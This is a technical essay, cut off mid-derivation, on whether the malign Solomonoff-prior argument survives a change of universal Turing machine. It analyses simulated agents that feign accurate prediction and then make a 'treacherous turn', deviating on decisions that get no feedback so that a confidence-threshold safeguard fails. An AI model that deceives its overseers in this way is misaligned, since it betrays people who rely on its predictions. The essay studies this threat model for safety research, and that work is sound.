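# How the malign-prior argument depends on the choice of universal Turing machine

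## Universal machines, the universal prior and the simulator argument

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous in the early 1970s. A predictor sees a stream of bits one at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. It considers every explanation of the stream that a computer could run, and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. No algorithm can compute the resulting probabilities exactly, but advocates value the method as an ideal, and some regard it as a solution to the philosophical problem of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, reviews that claim and doubts it.

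A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In this theory the language is a universal Turing machine, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Theorists have mostly treated the choice as a detail, because switching machines changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits.

In the 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano claimed that much of the weight in Solomonoff's scheme would go to programs that contain simulated agents. These agents would predict the stream accurately for a while to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. Writers on the subject call a prior with this property malign. Christiano's argument depends on the choice of universal machine because it compares the lengths of two kinds of program, and the machine determines those lengths.

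### Machines and programs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape for working memory. Solomonoff's theory uses monotone machines, which read input bits and write output bits from left to right and never erase an output bit. They are called monotone because more input can only extend the output.

A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a machine U as universal if, for every machine T, there is a finite bit string q such that U, on reading q followed by any input x, prints what T prints on reading x alone. The string q acts as an interpreter for T. Common programming languages are universal in much the same way, since a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in another.

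U reads only zeros and ones, with no blank to separate q from x. The program must therefore carry information about its own length, which makes it self-delimiting. Leon Lang describes one way to do this in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. The encoding starts with a run of ones, one for each binary digit of the program's length, followed by a zero, the length in binary, and the program itself. The five-bit program 10110 becomes 111 0 101 10110, with three ones because five in binary, 101, has three digits. The overhead is seven bits here and only 41 for a program of a million bits, because the number of digits in the length grows slowly.

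No self-delimiting program is the beginning of another. If a sequence of bits comes from fair coin tosses, the chance that it starts with a given n-bit program is 2^(−n), and the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. We can therefore use a program's length to assign it a probability.

In this setting, a hypothesis is any probability distribution over bit streams that a monotone machine can generate from coin flips. A program for the hypothesis "the stream is 010101 and so on" ignores the coin flips, while a program for "the stream is pure noise" copies them to the output. Programs between these extremes compute some physics and use the flips wherever the physics is random. The description length K_U(h) of a hypothesis h is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes U generate streams with the distribution h.

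### The universal prior

Now let the coin supply everything that U reads, program included. U becomes a random source of bit streams, and the universal prior M_U(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. The machine U in this definition is the reference machine. Written as a sum, the prior is

M_U(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all inputs p that make U print x,

where p stops at the bit that completes x. To predict, one divides. The probability that bit b comes next after x is M_U(xb) / M_U(x). Someone who has seen 0101 compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011.

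The coin spells out the shortest program for h with probability 2^(−K_U(h)), and from then on U behaves as h. It follows that, for every hypothesis h and every string x,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K_U(h)) · h(x).

This inequality is the dominance property. Each extra bit of description length halves the weight that the inequality guarantees. If one hypothesis needs 100 bits and another needs 110, their shortest programs start at odds of 1,024 to 1. Updating on data multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to those data. If two hypotheses have predicted equally well, their odds are unchanged even after a billion observations, so the description lengths still determine which has more weight.

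Sterkenburg argues that the proofs don't rely on the preference for short programs, although the scheme looks like a formal version of Occam's razor and its supporters often present it as one. The predictor is reliable in the long run because of dominance, which holds on every universal machine, including machines whose short programs nobody would think simple.

### The invariance theorem

The standard defence of an arbitrary choice of machine is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c, which depends on the two machines and on nothing else, such that for every hypothesis h

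|K_U(h) − K_V(h)| ≤ c.

The proof uses the fact that V is a monotone machine, so U has an interpreter for it. This interpreter is a string i such that U, on reading i followed by x, prints what V prints on reading x. If q is the shortest program for h on V, then iq is a program for h on U, and its length is the length of i plus K_V(h). So K_U(h) exceeds K_V(h) by at most the length of i. The same argument with the machines swapped, using an interpreter for U on V, gives the bound in the other direction. The number c, called the translation constant here, is the length of the longer interpreter.

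The same prefix gives the theorem for priors. With probability 2^(−length of i), the coin flips begin with i, after which U acts exactly like V. Hence M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−length of i) · M_V(x) for every string x, and each prior is at least a constant fraction of the other. Specialists in algorithmic information theory therefore tend to prove only what holds for every universal machine and to state probabilities only up to a constant factor, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes.

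Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates an interpreter with a version of Python in which the programmer has to type each letter of a command ten times. Python's exec command runs ordinary Python text, so almost every program is shortest in the new language if the programmer types exec the long way once and writes the rest in normal Python. The forty letters needed to type exec are the translation constant. Xu adds that if the new language had a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would escape it, since nearly all of them would run through exec. The shortest program for a given output may therefore run through a system that whoever chose the language never had in mind.

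As Sterkenburg explains, how reassuring the invariance theorem is depends on what is fixed first. If two machines are fixed and a sequence grows without limit, its description lengths per bit of data on the two machines converge, so in that sense the choice of machine stops mattering. But if the sequence is fixed first, one can choose two machines whose description lengths for it differ by any amount. Even when both machines are fixed, the theorem does not guarantee that their predictions converge on every sequence. The constant in the theorem can also be large. An interpreter of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, allows two priors to differ by a factor of about 10^301.

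### The bound on prediction errors

The main positive result about the universal prior is a limit on how often it can go wrong. Suppose first that the true stream α is deterministic, and let p_t be the probability that the predictor gave to the actual bit at step t. Multiply p_1 to p_n together and the product is at least M_U of the first n bits, which by dominance never falls below 2^(−K_U(α)). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and since 1 − p is never more than −ln p,

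sum over all t of (1 − p_t) ≤ K_U(α) · ln 2.

The left side is the total probability that the predictor places on wrong bits over all time. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, it is at most 693. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state this bound for any weighted mixture of hypotheses, where the right side is the logarithm of one over the true source's prior weight. They also give a counterpart for random sources, which bounds the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distances between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones at each step.

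Changing the reference machine changes K_U(α) by at most the translation constant, so it adds at most a fixed amount to the bound. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that compression and prediction work for any choice of universal machine. He argues that this does not carry over to agents that act on their predictions, because a badly chosen machine can lead them into drastic and lasting mistakes.

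The bound limits total error but not when errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter also prove a version for decisions, but they scale every loss to lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem then allows a total loss of more than a thousand units for a 1,000-bit source. A predictor could answer a billion trivial questions correctly, fail on the one question with a fortune at stake, and stay well within all these limits. More data beforehand would not help against a hypothesis that agrees with the truth on every observation until the important one. Defenders of the theory often reply to worries about the choice of machine that the differences disappear as observations accumulate, which is a fair reply for ordinary rival hypotheses but not for this kind.

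### The malign-prior argument

Christiano's argument supplies hypotheses of that kind. In his example, someone builds a camera, conditions the universal prior on the bits it records, and uses the resulting predictions to make decisions with large economic consequences. The argument then has the following steps, which Xu and Christiano present in broadly the same order.

1. Simple universes produce agents. A short program can specify a lawful universe and run it for any length of time, because the universal prior charges for program length and charges nothing for computation. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Over a long enough run, life may evolve somewhere in such a universe and spread through it. The program needs no line of code about agents.

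2. Some of these agents want influence beyond their own universe. If they find that their physics is simple, they can infer that their universe carries weight in the universal prior of anyone, anywhere, who uses one. What they do then affects the predictions that such a person receives. Not all civilisations have to care about this. If one in a thousand makes the attempt, the program behind it pays about 10 bits.

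3. They find an output channel, which is the rule by which the program turns events in its universe into output bits. The rule might be to read one particular cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants can work out which rules are short to state, and arrange matters at the places that those rules would read. They can use many places at once.

4. They send out somebody's data. With enough computing power they simulate other universes and look for predictors who use a universal prior to make important decisions. They then reproduce the stream that such a predictor observes. Assuming a reader of this kind saves them bits, and the literature calls the saving the anthropic update.

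5. Their program survives the evidence. It has predicted the camera correctly, so it keeps its weight while less accurate programs lose theirs. If it is also shorter than the programs that describe the camera's world directly, it ends up with most of the total.

6. They deviate. At a moment of their choosing the agents output something other than the true continuation, and the predictor acts on it. Christiano calls this the treacherous turn.

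Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes. The argument needs only one simple universe with interested inhabitants, and that universe has to be simple only compared with other programs that predict equally well.

An obvious objection to the last step is that a program that predicts correctly for a time and then switches seems bound to be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, since it has to contain the switch. Xu replies that the program contains no switch, only a universe whose agents decide to deviate through their own reasoning. This seems right, although the program still needs enough bits to specify a universe whose inhabitants happen to have suitable aims. Those bits are already counted in step 2, and their number doesn't have to grow with the date of the deviation.

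Step 3 is harder to defend. The simplest rules for reading a universe start at time zero, long before anyone is alive to control what they read. Christiano replies, as Xu reports, that the honest program has the same problem, because to predict a camera it must also specify where and when to start reading, and cameras also appear late in a universe's history. In later discussion, Christiano granted that the inhabitants could never observe which output rule their own program uses, so most of their efforts would go to channels that nobody reads. But he maintained that the rules they could control still far outnumber the rules that happen to pick out one camera, since its makers didn't consider how a program might locate it. He was confident of this, though he based it on judgement rather than a count of the rules.

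The agents might also lack a motive. Simulating other universes takes resources that they could use for things they value at home. Civilisations with opposed aims might cancel one another out. And if everybody who understands the argument refuses to rely on a universal prior, there is nobody left to influence. Xu discusses these objections and considers none decisive, though he allows that the amount of resources the simulations would take is an empirical matter. The objections affect how many bits are needed to account for the agents' behaviour, and those bits count in the comparison on any machine.

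### Direct hypotheses, simulator hypotheses and the margin

Xu gives the example of predicting what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from its beginning, and both must then pick out the person's typing. All three are direct hypotheses, meaning that they compute the physics of the predictor's world and read off the data stream, with no simulators involved. Xu suspects that the program for the entire universe is the shortest, because the early universe is simpler to describe than the Earth. Most of that program's length would then be used to locate one keyboard in all of space and time.

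His fourth program computes a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate this one, and it prints what the person types in that simulation. The program is a simulator hypothesis if the inhabitants output the data deliberately to influence the predictor later.

The margin on a machine U is the difference between the two description lengths:

margin = K_U(direct hypothesis) − K_U(simulator hypothesis).

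A positive margin favours the simulators. The direct side includes the bits that specify the laws and initial conditions of the predictor's world and the bits that locate the data stream within it. The simulator side includes the bits for the other universe and its output channel, for the chance that its inhabitants make the attempt, and for their choice of this data stream from all those they might have imitated.

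As long as the simulator and direct hypotheses fit the data equally well, the odds between their shortest programs stay at 2^margin to 1 in favour of the simulators. Suppose that these two hypotheses hold nearly all the remaining weight when the simulators deviate. The predictor then gives the simulators' false bit a probability of 1 / (1 + 2^(−margin)), which is one half at a margin of zero, 99.9 per cent at 10 bits, and 0.1 per cent at minus 10. The outcome is therefore in real doubt only when the margin is within a few bits of zero, while the two description lengths may each run to hundreds or thousands of bits. If the simulators gave the actual bit a probability of one in a thousand, the odds then move about 10 bits towards the direct hypothesis. If they ruled that bit out, their program is eliminated.

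The margin compares only the shortest program on each side, but many different universes could contain simulators, and their weights add. A thousand equally short programs whose inhabitants pushed in the same direction would together weigh about as much as one program 10 bits shorter. For single strings, this effect is limited by Levin's coding theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates. The theorem says that the combined weight of all programs for a string is within a constant factor of the weight of the shortest. Lang argues that the theorem probably fails for hypotheses, which can get a lot of weight from many longer programs. So a prior could be malign even if the margin is slightly negative. The margin is still the natural quantity to compare across machines, because the invariance theorem applies to both of its terms.

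### Three questions about the reference machine

It is unclear whether the conclusion holds on natural machines, meaning machines with no hypothesis built in on purpose. There is no agreed formal definition of a natural machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts a natural machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine on which the order is reversed. Neth argues that without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros. This difficulty is worse for the malign-prior argument, because most people can tell at a glance which of Neth's two machines is odd, but few have any intuition about whether a machine on which the Game of Life has a very short program is odd in the same way.

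Sterkenburg presents a theorem that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a computable set of weights for the hypotheses. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a related result of Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who showed that any way of acting in any environment is optimal on some universal machine. Somebody who wants a malign prior can therefore presumably contrive a machine that yields one, and so can somebody who wants a benign prior. If so, the claim that the universal prior is malign would be neither true nor false until its author named a machine.

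Whether the choice of universal machine can decide the comparison depends on how large the constants between machines are relative to the margin between malign programs and their competitors. Xu notes that the constant between two machines can be large, so the same program can have very different weights in two versions of the prior. If interpreters between the machines that people would seriously propose take a few dozen bits, and the margin is several hundred, the result is the same on all of them. If the interpreters take several hundred bits and the margin is a few dozen, the invariance theorem allows a change of machine to reverse the result.

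## What a change of machine does to the bit comparison

The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can change a single description length. The malign-prior argument depends on the difference between two description lengths, and a new machine may lengthen one while shortening the other. The limit on the difference is therefore looser than the limit on either length.

### How far the margin can move

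Take two universal machines, U and V. Let c1 be the length of the interpreter that makes U behave as V, and c2 the length of the interpreter that makes V behave as U. As in the proof of the invariance theorem, every hypothesis h then satisfies

K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + c1 and K_V(h) ≤ K_U(h) + c2.

In the move from U to V, a hypothesis can become at most c1 bits shorter and at most c2 bits longer. Write D for the direct hypothesis and S for the simulator hypothesis. Then

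margin on V − margin on U = [K_V(D) − K_U(D)] − [K_V(S) − K_U(S)].

Each bracket lies between −c1 and c2. The right side is largest when D grows by c2 bits and S shrinks by c1, and smallest when the two trade places. Hence

|margin on V − margin on U| ≤ c1 + c2.

If the magnitude of the margin on U is greater than c1 + c2, the margin on V has the same sign. Otherwise, the theorem does not determine the sign of the margin on V.

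The same limit holds when many universes contain suitable simulators and their weights add up. Adding the c2-bit interpreter as a prefix turns every simulator program on U into a program on V, so the group keeps at least 2^(−c2) of its combined weight. Translating from V to U reduces the group's weight by at most a factor of 2^c1. The odds between all simulator programs and all direct programs therefore change by a factor of at most 2^(c1 + c2).

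Suppose the margin on U is 40 bits and the interpreters have lengths c1 = 150 and c2 = 200. These figures and the others in the table are invented. The third machine, W, has interpreters of the same lengths as V's.

| Machine | Direct hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis | Margin | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1,040 bits | 1,000 bits | 40 | 2^40 to 1 for the simulators |
| V | 900 bits | 1,180 bits | −280 | 2^280 to 1 for the direct hypothesis |
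| W | 1,240 bits | 1,200 bits | 40 | 2^40 to 1 for the simulators |

On U, the simulator hypothesis is ahead by 40 bits, a factor of about a trillion. On V, the direct hypothesis is 140 bits shorter and the simulator hypothesis 180 bits longer, so the simulator hypothesis is behind by 280 bits, a factor of about 10^84. Both changes are within the limits, and the inequality allows any margin on V from −310 to 390 bits. A shift of 41 bits toward the direct hypothesis, less than an eighth of the 350 allowed, would have been enough to put the simulator hypothesis behind.

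An upper limit on the shift doesn't show that any machine comes near it. But choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing weights for the hypotheses, and Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) showed how free that choice is in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. They use a standard definition of a universal machine, in which every program that prints anything consists of a code word for some machine T followed by a program for T. The length of the code word fixes the weight of T. The weights can be any positive numbers that an algorithm can approximate from below and that sum to at most 1. The definition of universality therefore allows a machine to give D and S very different weights.

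There is no longest interpreter, so no finite margin is safe against every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if the claim holds for every choice of universal machine. By that standard, the inequality alone cannot make either "the prior is malign" or "the prior is benign" a prediction of the theory.

### When the interpreter cancels

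Machine W in the table has interpreters just as long as V's, and its margin is the same as U's. This happens when W has nothing built in that helps with either hypothesis. The shortest program for D on W is then the 200-bit interpreter for U followed by U's shortest program for D, and the shortest program for S begins with the same 200 bits. Subtracting one length from the other removes the interpreter:

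margin on W = (200 + 1,040) − (200 + 1,000) = 40.

This result would hold even if the interpreter were a million bits long. In Wood and colleagues' terms, the part of W's prior that runs through the code word for U is U's own prior multiplied by 2^(−200). Within that part, the same factor multiplies the probability of every hypothesis, so it cancels when we calculate the odds between any two.

We can put both cases into one formula. Call the shortcut for h on V the number of bits that V saves on h compared with the route through U:

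shortcut(h) = K_U(h) + c2 − K_V(h).

It is never negative, because the route through U is always open, and it is at most c1 + c2. Substituting it into the definition of the margin gives

margin on V = margin on U + shortcut(S) − shortcut(D).

On the invented machine V, the shortcut for the direct hypothesis is 340 bits and the shortcut for the simulators is 20, so the margin is 40 + 20 − 340 = −280. On W both shortcuts are zero.

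Under the formula, anyone who uses the choice of machine as an objection to the malign-prior argument has to name something that one machine can encode in few bits and that only one of the two hypotheses needs. Pointing out that interpreters between machines can be long isn't enough. Loops, arithmetic and memory management don't qualify, because both programs use them to compute a universe step by step and read something off it. A machine with these built in shortens both programs by about the same amount. Built-in physics also shortens both if the simulators live under the same physical laws as the predictor. The remaining candidates are the parts the programs don't share, such as the laws of a different universe or the rule that locates a particular camera.

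Defending the argument on every reasonable machine also requires showing that the shortcuts on those machines differ by less than the margin. Whether the shortcuts cancel depends on the particular pair of programs and the particular machine, and the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that they do.

### The detour through exec

The tenfold version of Python in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which Xu calls python^10, shows why cancellation may be common among machines that are merely awkward. Its tenfold rule applies to every letter and digit outside quotation marks. At first sight, the rule makes every program about ten times as long, which would also make the difference in length between any two programs ten times as large.

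In ordinary Python, the command that prints "Hello, world!" takes 22 characters. Under the tenfold rule, it takes 67 characters typed out in full, or 66 if you type exec in the long form and put the ordinary command after it in brackets and quotation marks. The saving grows quickly with the number of letters and digits outside quotation marks. A program with a thousand of them would need 9,000 extra characters typed out in full, but only 44 through exec, with 40 for the word exec and four for the brackets and quotation marks.

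Suppose, again with invented figures, that the direct hypothesis takes 1,040 such characters in Python and the simulator hypothesis takes 1,000. The gap of 40 characters would grow to 400 in python^10 without exec, but with exec each program grows by 44 characters and the gap remains 40.

The detour also protects a hypothesis that a language singles out. Imagine a designer who applies the tenfold rule only to commands that the simulator program uses. The shortest simulator program would then put those commands inside exec and pay 44 characters, however many of them the designer had penalised. In general, for any language L that V can interpret,

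K_V(h) ≤ (length of V's interpreter for L) + K_L(h),

and the cheapest detour sets the largest penalty that V can impose. Removing exec from the language would not remove the cap. As Xu points out, the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would then be to write an interpreter for some other language in python^10 and continue in that language. The penalty would be larger, but it would still not grow with the program.

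Even a capped penalty can be large. At eight bits a character, 44 characters come to 352 bits, which would be more than enough to overturn a margin of 40 bits if only one of the two hypotheses had to take the detour. The cap also applies only to penalties. A language might instead shorten a hypothesis, for instance by including the laws of some universe as a single command, and exec does not cancel that reduction. The reduction is limited by c1, the length of the interpreter that lets U simulate the new language, because the interpreter has to contain whatever the language has built in.

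Xu also uses exec as an analogy for the simulators, in which the route through their universe corresponds to exec. The analogy is helpful for thinking about program length, but exec passes on exactly the text it receives, whereas inhabitants with their own aims can alter what they pass on.

### Why more data does not settle it

Neth uses the term "convergence reply" for the claim that evidence eventually overrides the choice of machine. The reply works well against ordinary rivals of the truth. Suppose that the true source assigns probability 1 to every bit that occurs and a rival assigns 0.9. The rival loses log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, relative to the true source with each observation. Even if a peculiar machine gave this rival an advantage of 350 bits, the whole allowance in the example above, about 2,300 observations would cancel it.

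Rathmanner and Hutter state a strong form of the theorem behind the reply. If a computable source generates the stream, then with probability 1 the predictor's probabilities for all future events, however remote, converge to the source's. This holds for every universal machine, so predictors built on different machines also converge to one another.

The mechanism depends on wrong predictions. S and D make the same predictions until the simulators deviate, so until then their relative odds remain the odds set by the choice of machine.

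Nelson Goodman's "grue" emeralds have the same structure. Neth uses them to illustrate how two hypotheses can fit the data equally well. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every green emerald observed so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as much as "all emeralds are green". A machine could favour a version of the grue hypothesis in which the colour changes after the thousandth emerald. It could favour several such dates, but it could not give every possible date a large weight, because the weights add up to at most 1. Each time a favoured date passes and the emeralds stay green, the evidence rules out that version. Simulators are harder to rule out this way because they can wait for a decision that matters to them, and nothing the predictor observes before then counts against them.

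This is consistent with the convergence theorem. Each simulator program that makes a definite false prediction loses all its weight when the true bit arrives. Since the weights have a finite sum, the share belonging to programs that will later fail in this way must eventually shrink towards zero, though the theorem does not limit how long this takes.

A more detailed bound that Rathmanner and Hutter report does not rule out deviation by the simulators either. For a computable stream, the probability of a wrong prediction at step n lies, up to constant factors, between 2^(−K(n)) and C · 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the description length of the number n and C depends on the complexity of the stream but not on n. For example, the predictor gives a zero a slightly higher probability after a million ones than after 982,093 ones, because a million is easier to describe and a program that breaks the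 pattern there is shorter. But C depends on description lengths, and therefore on the machine. On a machine where simulators hold nearly all the weight at step n, C must be at least about 2^K(n). The upper limit is then at least about 1, so it allows the simulators to deviate.

The argument requires the simulators to match the direct hypothesis very closely. If they lost only a millionth of a bit per observation through imperfect imitation, they would lose 1,000 bits over a billion observations, far more than the largest margin in the example. With enough data, they would then fall behind on U, V and W alike. Simulators who can compute the predictor's world exactly lose nothing in this way. Xu mentions that the use of a universal prior might depend on fine historical detail, in which case a simulation precise enough to be useful would take more resources. Whether the choice of machine has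 a lasting effect therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the simulators have the resources to achieve.

### What counts as a short sequence

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter apply the convergence reply to the choice of machine. They say this choice is an issue only for "short" sequences. They grant that for any short string x and any finite continuation y, some machine predicts y after x, but as x gets longer, the prediction stops depending on the machine. They add that a predictor can lengthen x by putting its background knowledge in front of the observations.

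The required sequence length depends on the hypotheses being compared. If a false hypothesis loses r bits per observation, (c1 + c2)/r observations are enough to cancel any advantage it gained from the change of machine. In the earlier example, with the invented interpreters and the rival that assigns 0.9, this number is 2,300. It grows without limit as r approaches zero. For D and S, r is zero until the deviation, so even a billion bits of camera footage from before then are not enough. The reply is therefore sound for the rivals that Rathmanner and Hutter had in mind but fails for D and S.

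They also state a bound on future errors, which might seem to rescue the reply. After n observations x, the expected total of all later errors is at most

(K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2 + a constant,

where K(μ | x) is the number of bits needed to describe the true source μ to someone who already has x. Their example is a stream that repeats one complicated image whose description takes about a million bits. Before the first image, the bound allows errors in proportion to that million. After one image it allows very few, because the source only has to copy what has already appeared. A long history can therefore be worth a great deal. But the remaining allowance is too generous to exclude a treacherous turn. For a typical n around a billion, K(n) is at least about 30 bits, which leaves room for some 20 units of error, and a single confident false prediction uses at most two. The constant at the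 end depends on the machine as well.

Sterkenburg measures performance by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual bit. A predictor that gave that bit a probability of 1/1,024 loses 10 bits. He proves that on every sequence, a mixture's total loss is at most −log w more than that of any component with weight w. Since U can run V through a 150-bit interpreter, the predictor on U never loses more than 150 bits more in total than the predictor on V.

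Suppose that D and S are deterministic and account for nearly all the weight on programs consistent with the data. Up to the deviation, the predictor on U has lost about 1,000 bits, the length of its leading program, and the predictor on V has lost about 900. At the deviation, which is the one decision the simulators cared about, the predictor on U is almost certain of the wrong answer. It gives the true bit a probability of about 2^(−40) and loses 40 more bits, while the predictor on V loses almost nothing. The final difference is 140 bits, which is within the guarantee. Once the true bit arrives, both predictors follow the direct hypothesis and agree from then on, as the convergence theorem requires.

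### Wentworth's objection and decisions without feedback

John Wentworth made the large-data argument in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He argued that, with enough data, the universal predictor does as well as the best program in any computable world. Simulators who depart from the truth lose their influence, so in the long run they cannot use it to distort predictions. He concluded that the problem must go away if people feed the predictor enough data before asking for any output. He acknowledged that nobody can know how much is enough, because the guarantee contains an uncomputable constant. In the error bound, that constant is the description length of the true source, which changes with the machine.

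Christiano replied that simulators can keep their influence if some important decisions give the predictor no feedback and the simulators can recognise those decisions. They then make false predictions only on those decisions. Because the true bit never enters the data, a false prediction doesn't reduce their odds, which remain at 2^margin to 1 for the next occasion. The effect of the machine is then permanent. Christiano agreed that the problem would be unimportant if feedback followed every important decision and left people time to recover from a catastrophe.

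Wentworth preferred the feedback framing to his own, but he understood feedback as information that people could supply in advance. They would need to know the right answer in every class of cases that some agent in the hypothesis space could recognise, and put such cases into the training data. Christiano answered that they would also have to find the relevant inputs beforehand or, failing that, survive the first mistake.

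A single training case on which the simulators give a wrong answer changes the bit comparison more than any number of cases on which they agree with the direct hypothesis.

Simulators who expect feedback could hedge, and then the choice of machine would matter again. Each hedged deviation would use up about 10 bits of the margin, so a 40-bit margin would allow four deviations before the odds were even, and a 390-bit margin, the largest that the invented interpreters allow on V, would allow 39.

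In the same discussion, Christiano gave a figure for how small the margin must be for one proposed safeguard, a confidence threshold, to work. With this safeguard, a predictor declines to answer when hypotheses with appreciable weight disagree. It fails once the malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, because the predictor then treats the honest answer as negligible. The shortest benign program must therefore be at most about 30 bits longer than its malign rival. The margin on the invented machine U is 40 bits, so the safeguard fails there. A change of machine that moved the margin by 10 bits in favour of the direct hypothesis would bring the safeguard to the point where it begins to work, even though the simulators would still have a billion times as much weight.

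## Machines built to favour or to handicap the simulators

The margins in the example above are invented, but one can construct a universal machine with almost any margin. The method comes from work on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can behave extremely badly if someone chooses the machine to make it do so.

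### Mixing a component into a universal prior

Their constructions rest on a short lemma. Take a universal prior M, a hypothesis h that a machine can generate, and two positive fractions q and r that add up to at most 1. Then

M′ = q · M + r · h

is also a universal prior. To see why, write M as a weighted sum of all hypotheses in which every weight is positive. M′ multiplies each of these weights by q and then adds r to the weight of h. No weight falls to zero and the total stays at most 1, which is all that universality requires.

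With q = 0.001 and r = 0.999, the hypothesis h starts with at least 99.9 per cent of the probability. The weight of every other hypothesis falls to a thousandth of its former value, which is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to its description length.

### Two priors that disable AIXI

In this setting, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action the agent takes. The universal machine takes both a program and the agent's actions as input, so running it with a random program produces a random environment.

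The indifference prior works on an agent with a finite lifetime, one that gives no weight to rewards after some step m. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine treats the first m bits of its program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1, then runs U on the rest of the program with the altered actions. With m = 3, if the agent plays 110 and the mask is 101, U receives 011. Since the mask comes from coin flips, U receives each of the eight possible triples equally often, whatever the agent does. Rewards up to step m therefore don't depend on the agent's actions, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

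The machine is still universal because a mask of zeros changes nothing. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that the designer has picked. Let π be any computable policy and ξ any universal prior over environments. The designer constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

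ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. By the lemma, ξ′ is universal.

While the agent obeys π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Its belief in ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), or 99 per cent for ε = 0.01, however long it lives. Disobeying is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Obeying is therefore the only optimal action whenever it is worth more than ε, and the agent has no reason to test the threat unless it expects almost no reward from π.

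It follows that a suitable universal prior can make any policy the only optimal one for an agent with a finite lifetime. The result also undermines the measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which is an agent's expected reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own machine, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

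### The lengths of the interpreters

Leike and Hutter list upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters between an ordinary machine U and their bad machines. Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds the bounds for what he calls the Gödel prior.

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
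| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log2 ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + O(1) | 0 |

The middle column gives the number of bits needed to describe the bad machine to U. Each bad machine uses U as a subroutine, so its description includes a program for U, of length K(U). The other terms cover what the designer added, such as the lifetime m or the policy π, and O(1) is a fixed number of bits for the instructions that join the parts.

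The last column gives the length of an interpreter for U on each machine. On the indifference machine, the program has to start with a mask of m zeros, so an agent with a lifetime of a million steps needs a million-bit interpreter. On the dogmatic machine with ε = 1/1,000, the interpreter takes 10 bits, and no environment is more than 10 bits harder to describe than it was on U. (This entry matches the thesis, where ξ has weight ε. The 2015 proof uses a weight of ε/2, which adds one bit.) A prior can therefore control an agent for life even when the interpreter is only 10 bits long.

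The Gödel prior targets a computable approximation to AIXI that follows only policies whose value it can prove. Its machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for the whole numbers, and would print an absurd value if it found one. If PA is consistent, the machine behaves exactly like U, which is why the table shows a zero. But PA cannot prove this, so the approximation never verifies any policy. This does not affect the malign-prior argument, because every program does the same thing on both machines and the margin stays the same.

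### A machine with the simulators built in

Leike and Hutter don't discuss simulators. The two machines that follow are derivations from their lemma, not published results.

Let S be a simulator program that reproduces the predictor's data until its inhabitants deviate, and let k be any whole number. The machine V_S works as follows.

- If the first input bit is 1, it runs S.
- If the input starts with 0 followed by k more zeros, it runs U on the rest of the input.
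- If the input starts with 0 followed by anything else, it prints nothing.

V_S is universal because it can run anything that U can run, at an extra cost of k + 1 bits. Its prior is the mixture from the lemma with q = 2^(−k−1) and r = ½:

M_{V_S}(x) = ½ · S(x) + 2^(−k−1) · M_U(x).

The simulator hypothesis now has a description length of 1. The direct hypothesis D can be reached only through U, so its length is K_U(D) + k + 1. Subtracting gives

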